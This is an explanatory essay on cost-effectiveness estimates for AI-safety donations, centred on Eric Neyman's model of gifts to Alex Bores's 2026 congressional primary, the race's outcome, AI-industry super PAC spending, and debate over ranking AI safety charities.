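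Opinions differ even more about how much money should go to AI at all. The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed in 2024 would on average have given AI 26.8 per cent of the effective altruism movement's money, and their answers ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. Coefficient, the field's largest funder, gave a larger share in 2025, when roughly a third of the money it directed went to technical AI safety, security and field-building. However, the leaders were guests at an event whose organisers had chosen them partly for their knowledge of fundraising and the movement's public image, not of AI.

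## Cost-effectiveness models, and one tested by an election

A survey asks leaders to guess in one step what a hire or a gift is worth. A cost-effectiveness model splits that guess into smaller ones that other people can check. For AI risk, every such model needs the same chain. Money pays for an activity, such as a training course or an advertisement. The activity produces an intermediate result, such as a new researcher or a seat in Congress, and that result changes the probability of a catastrophe. The price of reducing risk is then

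cost per basis point = cost of one intermediate result ÷ basis points of risk that it removes

When a model multiplies its inputs together, their errors multiply too. If a model has four inputs, each of which could easily be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the answer could just as easily be nine times too high or too low. If all four inputs are off by a factor of three and push the answer in the same direction, it will be off by a factor of 81.

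### Models that stop before the risk

Many models leave out the last step because nobody has good evidence for it. Some of them estimate the cost of creating a career. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman (2025) guesses that training programmes can create one extra career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million. He assumes that a low two-digit percentage of a programme's fellows have such a career because of the fellowship. At 15 per cent, his range implies a cost of $75,000 to $150,000 per fellow.

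The cost per extra career is most sensitive to that percentage. If only 5 per cent of the fellows owed their careers to the programme, each extra career would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, with the same budget and number of graduates. BlueDot Impact's career grants average $59,000. Each extra career gained through them would cost about $390,000 if 15 per cent of recipients would not otherwise have entered the field, and $118,000 if half would not have.

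Models of public communication have a similar gap. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, of Manifund, published a cost-effectiveness analysis of YouTube channels on AI safety, as Chen mentions in the replies to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025). A donor can find out what a video cost and how long people watched it, but must then judge what a minute of viewing is worth. In an invented example, a $50,000 video gets 2.5 million minutes of viewing, or 50 minutes per dollar, and a $5,000 briefing film gets 1,000 minutes from congressional staff, or 0.2 minutes per dollar. The video is 250 times cheaper per minute, so it is the better purchase only if a minute of a staff member's attention is worth less than 250 minutes of the public's. A donor can't determine that from viewing figures.

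A donor can still use a model that stops early to choose between two similar courses or two similar channels, because the missing step is roughly the same for both. But the donor can't use it to compare a course with a channel, or either of them with an election campaign.

### The price of a seat in Congress

Neyman's main model estimates the reduction in risk itself. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, announced on 20 October 2025 that he was running for Congress. His Manhattan district is so Democratic that the winner of the June Democratic primary was nearly certain to take the seat. In a post published the same day as the announcement, Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning and called gifts to the campaign one of the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk from AI.

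An extra vote changes the result only if the race is close, so Neyman estimated the chance that Bores would narrowly lose. In his simplest version, the winner's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 percentage points, so the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Neyman also gave Bores a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, an even chance of coming second. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 90 chance that Bores loses by less than one point. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes are about 1.1 points, so the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes is about 1.2 per cent. Neyman then ran a simulation that drew each candidate's vote share at random around his own forecast, and he used its result of 1.6 per cent.

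| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of one extra vote | $300 |
| Cost of 1,000 extra votes | $300,000 |
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
| Cost of one more percentage point of winning chance | About $190,000 |
| The same, if a launch-day dollar is worth 2.5 later ones | About $75,000 |
| The same, after a 10% discount for provoking opponents | About $85,000 |

With the even spread of margins in place of the simulation, the last figure would be about $108,000.

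The multiplier of 2.5 reflects how early money helps campaigns win endorsements. Unions and politicians prefer to back someone who looks likely to win, and a large first-day total gives that impression. Political operatives told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. He stayed near the bottom of that range because operatives have an incentive to make donors hurry. For gifts made later in 2025, he used a multiplier of 2, which put the cost of one more point at about $105,000.

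Election law required the campaign to return the general-election half of a $7,000 gift if Bores lost in June. Neyman put the chance of this at 80 per cent, so the second $3,500 had an expected cost of only $700. It still added to the fundraising totals that impress possible endorsers, an effect he thought accounted for at least half the value of an early gift.

The cost per vote is the weakest estimate in this half of the model, and Neyman warned readers not to trust it very much. He started from $100 for a typical primary, based on experts' casual remarks and his own sense of how campaigns work, then tripled it because the district was rich and advertising there was expensive.

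Michael Dickens, who also writes about where to donate, rebuilt the model with ranges in place of most of the single numbers. He agreed with its structure and, after searching for research for 15 minutes, thought $300 a vote was about right. But he was much less sure of that figure, and the top of his middle range for it was ten times the bottom. For gifts made in 2025 after the launch, he estimated that one more percentage point would cost between $36,000 and $380,000, and he gave a 50 per cent chance that the true figure lay outside that range. He inferred that Neyman's equivalent range was about $49,000 to $210,000.

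Dickens also suspected that a 10 per cent discount for provoking opponents was too small. He partly excused the figure by saying, wrongly, that super PACs cannot advertise for or against particular candidates. They can if they don't coordinate with a campaign, and Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores by name. A super PAC's dollar may still be worth less than a campaign's own, because the group cannot plan with the candidate and its money does less to attract endorsements. Neyman guessed that a super PAC's dollar was worth about a quarter as much as an early gift.

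### From a seat to basis points

Neyman estimated the effect of a win on risk by multiplying four numbers. He thought the probability of an existential catastrophe would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He gave Congress 10 per cent of the government's influence, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI. He then doubled the result, because about half of Bores's expected impact would come from other routes, such as becoming a cabinet secretary:

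5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points

At $85,000 per percentage point, 100 points of winning chance cost $8.5 million, so a basis point costs about $4.25 million. The $85,000 figure is a marginal price, so spending $8.5 million would not have guaranteed winning the seat.

By assuming 2 per cent, Neyman gave Bores more than ten times the influence of an average member of Congress, since an equal share for each of the 535 members would be about 0.19 per cent. He reasoned that Bores might have been the only member to make AI safety his first priority, and that few legislators understand the AI bills they sponsor. Members can also sometimes insert items into multi-trillion-dollar budget bills, and Neyman thought one who cared most about AI safety could plausibly get $1 billion for it. But new members usually lack the seniority to do this, and Neyman gave no example of one who had.

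Small disagreements about these inputs change the price more than the whole dispute over the price of votes does. If the 5, 10 and 2 per cent were each half as large, a win would remove only a quarter of a basis point, and the price would rise to $34 million. If each were twice as large, the price would fall to about $530,000. These two prices differ by a factor of 64, while the ends of Dickens's range differ by a factor of 11.

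The model also left out what Micah Lasher, the favourite, would do if elected. The value of electing Bores is the difference between the two. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher later pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. If Lasher would do half as much as Bores, the cost doubles to $8.5 million per basis point. That adjustment may be too large. The commitments that Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* lists for Lasher concern data centres, mass surveillance and wage insurance. Bores wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch, which bear much more directly on catastrophe.

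Neyman did count one cost that donors often forget. Gifts to candidates are public, and he thought the Trump administration was probably rejecting some job applicants for having supported Democrats. He expressed the harm as a fraction of the good that electing Bores would do. A technical researcher who is likely to give $7,000 to Bores and to a few similar candidates later should go ahead, by his estimate, if

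(chance of wanting a federal job) × (value in that job, compared with electing Bores) < 2%

Suppose a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of wanting such a job and would do 3 per cent as much good in it as Bores would in Congress. The product is 0.3 per cent, so giving is clearly better. Neyman lowered the threshold to 1 per cent for policy specialists, because an administration would probably look harder at their politics. A specialist with a 50 per cent chance of wanting the job and the same 3 per cent value would be above that threshold, at 1.5 per cent, and should keep the money or give it somewhere less visible.

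### The result

Bores came second to Lasher on 23 June 2026. With most of the votes counted, Transformer reported 39 per cent for Lasher and 35 per cent for Bores. Neyman had expected 35 per cent for Lasher and 25 per cent for Bores, so his candidate did ten points better than forecast.

If 90,000 people voted, as in the district's three previous primaries, the four-point gap was about 3,600 votes. At $300 each, those votes would have cost about $1.1 million. Every additional 10,000 voters would widen the gap by 400 votes and add $120,000 to the cost. If every new Bores voter had switched from Lasher, half as many would have been enough, since each switch changes the margin by two votes.

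Super PACs that supported Bores spent more than $19 million, over 17 times that $1.1 million. At $300 a vote, $19 million should have brought in about 63,000 votes, twice as many as he received in total. The simplest explanation is that the other side had nearly as much money. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, for a total of about $18 million. That left Bores with an advantage of about $1 million in outside money, which would buy about 3,300 votes at $300 each.

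Diminishing returns explain some of the rest. Once every likely voter has seen a candidate's advertisement a dozen times, another showing changes few minds. By April 2026 Neyman thought that $3,500 would win about five votes, or $700 a vote, because far more money had entered the race than he had expected. He estimated that raising the chance of winning by one percentage point then cost a little under $350,000, about four times as much as on launch day. Much of the outside money arrived even later.

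Leading the Future's attack may also have helped its target. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Bores rose to national prominence as the group's top target. Traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning when the group entered the race in November and 31 per cent the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, and the gap was four points or less in the May polls. The attack also provoked a backlash that brought in much of the $19 million. Neyman had reduced his estimate of a gift's value by 10 per cent because the gift might provoke this super PAC. If each dollar spent attacking Bores brought in more than a dollar of support for him, Neyman should perhaps have raised the estimate instead. But the coverage, the money and Bores's own campaigning all changed over the same months,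 and we can't tell from a single race which of them moved voters.

None of this makes the October price wrong, because it applied to a few thousand dollars given on the first day, before either side had spent its millions. Using it to predict the effect of $19 million would be a mistake. But the result shows that such a price can quickly go out of date in a race that attracts rich opponents.

### What one loss can prove

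Bores's defeat is only weak evidence against Neyman's figure of a 20 per cent chance of victory, because a candidate with that chance loses four times out of five. The market price in November implied a 10 per cent chance. An observer who thought the two figures equally likely to be right before the election should, after the loss, put the market's at 53 per cent and Neyman's at 47. The narrow margin of defeat, if anything, favours Neyman's figure.

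A long record of forecasts would be more informative. Suppose Neyman gave each of 50 candidates a 20 per cent chance of winning. If his forecasts were sound, about ten should win. If the races were also independent, the chance of two or fewer winning would be just over one in a thousand, so that result would be good reason to stop trusting his forecasts.

Researchers could not realistically collect enough election results to confirm that $85,000 raises a candidate's chance of winning from 20 to 21 per cent. They would need about 25,600 similar races with the extra money and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. All 435 House seats are up for election every two years, so even if every seat had a suitable race, collecting the data would take about 235 years. Researchers can test some of the inputs far more cheaply. A campaign could send leaflets to randomly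 chosen streets in a primary and compare the results by precinct, which would give a better estimate of the cost per vote than experts' casual remarks.

### The super PACs in November

The Bores race was part of a larger contest between two donor networks. Leading the Future had raised $125 million from investors and technology executives, and Public First Action had raised $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit reports each network's record in the November midterms.

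| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI rules | Stricter oversight | Light federal rules |
| Spending on the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| In the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. A group that backed 48 candidates who each had a 90 per cent chance of winning would expect about 43 victories even if its advertisements had no effect. Public First won less often, but it also picked harder races.

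Spending on close races went badly for both sides. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The same network spent over $500,000 on Republicans in Montana and North Carolina who also lost. Public First backed several losing Republicans too, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. A strong national swing to the Democrats probably decided most of these races.

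The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised days before the vote. The Intercept thinks the groups pulled back when they saw how unpopular the industry had become. Leading the Future says money does more in primaries, where few voters know the candidates. The field experiments on persuasion found an average effect of zero in general elections, which supports focusing on primaries whatever the group's real motive.

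A few million dollars may have been enough for Public First to get the result it wanted in a primary. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a challenger in North Carolina with more than $1.6 million in support from the group. Two state lawmakers who wrote AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, also won seats with its support. Neyman had named Wiener as a donation opportunity nearly as good as Bores. Judging political giving by Bores alone would miss these cases, though Wiener or Rutinel might have won without Public First.

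Helping a candidate win does not guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Such groups may care more about frightening or encouraging other politicians than about winning any one seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, sent such a signal in 2024 by spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost that year but won a Senate race in 2026.

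By November, the signal from the Bores race had become mixed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given Leading the Future $25 million, but after the primary he dropped plans to give another $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees. If the race caused those protests, the losing side deprived its opponents of more money than it had spent. Neyman's model doesn't include this possible benefit of losing. Its 10 per cent discount partly reflects the opposite risk, that a defeat would make other politicians afraid of super PACs.

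Neyman's figures can also be used to estimate roughly how cost-effective the whole Public First campaign was. If its $63 million raised the chances of 17 candidates by an average of 5 percentage points each, it produced 0.85 of an extra seat. If each winner were worth as much as Neyman thought Bores was, the campaign lowered the risk by 1.7 basis points, at $37 million per basis point. Few of the candidates cared as much about AI as Bores did, so a tenth of his value may be closer, which would raise the cost to about $370 million per basis point. The 5 points are a guess, and the money could have won anything from no extra seats to several.

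### What a basis point should cost

These prices mean little without others to compare them with. Estimates from earlier sections give some, although their methods differ greatly.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Main guess |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman, gifts to Bores on launch day | $4.25 million | A win removes 2 basis points |
| Dickens's middle range for later gifts in 2025 | $1.8 million to $19 million | The same |
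| Neyman, gifts to Bores in April 2026 | About $17 million | The same |
| $3 million of lobbying at Kang's rates | $6 billion | The law removes 1 basis point |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, including nuclear and biological defences | Up to $40 billion | The package removes 10 basis points |
| $400 billion on Jones's baseline curve | About $800 billion | Early spending achieves little |

The lowest and highest prices differ by a factor of several hundred thousand. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what the money achieves, which is the least certain step in every row. Jones also asked what a whole country should spend over a decade, while Neyman chose the best small opportunity he could find. The first few thousand dollars in a field should be far more productive than the average dollar of a national programme, though perhaps not 200,000 times more.

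Almost all of Neyman's possible answers are bargains by the standards of public policy. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so Neyman's price could be 15,000 times too low and the gift would still be worth more than it cost. This doesn't help a donor much, because dozens of other gifts would pass the same test. A stricter test is to compare Neyman's price with what the donor would pay to reduce risk by the same amount in some other way.

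Donors in the effective altruism movement sometimes use $100 million per basis point as a rough bar for a good bet, though $3.5 billion has also circulated as the most worth paying for a basis point. Launch-day gifts to Bores pass the $100 million bar by a factor of more than 20, and gifts at the April price pass it by a factor of nearly six. The latter would fail if their estimated benefit were halved three more times, for instance if Lasher would do half as much good as Bores, a new member had half the influence that Neyman supposed and the government mattered half as much. None of those changes is extreme, so a donor could accept nearly all of Neyman's reasoning and still have sent the money elsewhere.

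Few other ways of spending money on AI risk have a cost-effectiveness estimate. Neyman thought that $8.5 million would create about ten careers in AI governance, and that ten careers were probably substantially worse than having Bores in Congress, but perhaps by less than a factor of ten. That implies each career is worth between 0.02 and 0.2 basis points, so a basis point costs between about $4 million and $43 million. Training could therefore be almost as good as a promising campaign, even for someone who prefers the campaign.

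Such estimates can be checked by applying them to the whole field's spending. If all of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026 reduced risk at $4.25 million per basis point, it would lower the risk by more than four percentage points in a single year, nearly eliminating a total risk of 5 per cent. At $100 million per basis point, the same money would lower the risk by about 0.19 percentage points, which is easier to believe. A price near Neyman's can therefore hold only for a few unusual opportunities.

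### Whether anyone could rank the charities

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes detailed cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes, and many donors follow its advice. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi asked on a forum for effective altruists whether anything similar existed for AI safety. He wanted estimates, even rough ones, of how much a $10 million donation to a particular organisation would lower the risk of extinction.

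Dickens replied that no such evaluator existed and that nobody could produce those numbers with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An analyst would have to make up inputs on which readers widely disagree, and changing them would greatly change the ranking. He still thought people should publish more estimates, and pointed to models Nuño Sempere had built in 2021.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, gave further reasons in her reply to Trazzi. The field changes so fast that an estimate may be useless within a few years. Research methods go in and out of fashion, and a group that works with one political party can lose much of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, including one that took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also thought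 that few small and medium-sized donors would act on the estimates. Comparing AI charities with GiveWell's would also raise hard philosophical questions, such as how many beings the far future will contain and how much they count.

The Bores model supports Zabel's point about speed. Its price for a percentage point quadrupled in six months, and after eight months the opportunity was gone. An evaluator that took a year to review each charity would have published its verdict on Bores after the election. But her point about the number of donors is weaker now, because Anthropic's employees have since pledged about $23 billion in shares, and many will be choosing charities for the first time. Even if most hire advisers, public estimates would let them check the advice.

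Donors who have already decided to give to AI safety also don't need to compare it with global health. They only need to choose among AI safety groups, and the size of the far future matters much less to that choice.

Chen thinks incentives are a large part of the problem. Open Philanthropy and Longview could fund their work without publishing their analyses, and publishing would expose them to criticism. The field is also so small that a reviewer may have to criticize a colleague's friend. One of Longview's staff explained in the same discussion that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it offers its advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year. A donor with $5,000 can't use those estimates unless someone publishes them.

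Publishing a cost-effectiveness model lets people who know the facts correct its inputs, which they can't do if only one funder sees it. Dickens had linked to a model of AnimalHarmBench, a test of how AI systems treat the interests of animals. About two hours later, Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the project had cost around $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. If the rest of the model was right, the project was about ten times as cost-effective as the model had estimated.

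Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more modest kind of evaluation. An analyst would state some assumptions about AI, estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true, and make separate estimates for people with other views. Neyman's model already allows this, since he listed his inputs so that readers could replace them. The launch-day gift costs about $1.1 million per basis point if a reader assumes that wise government would lower the risk by 20 percentage points instead of 5, and $42.5 million if they assume only half a percentage point.
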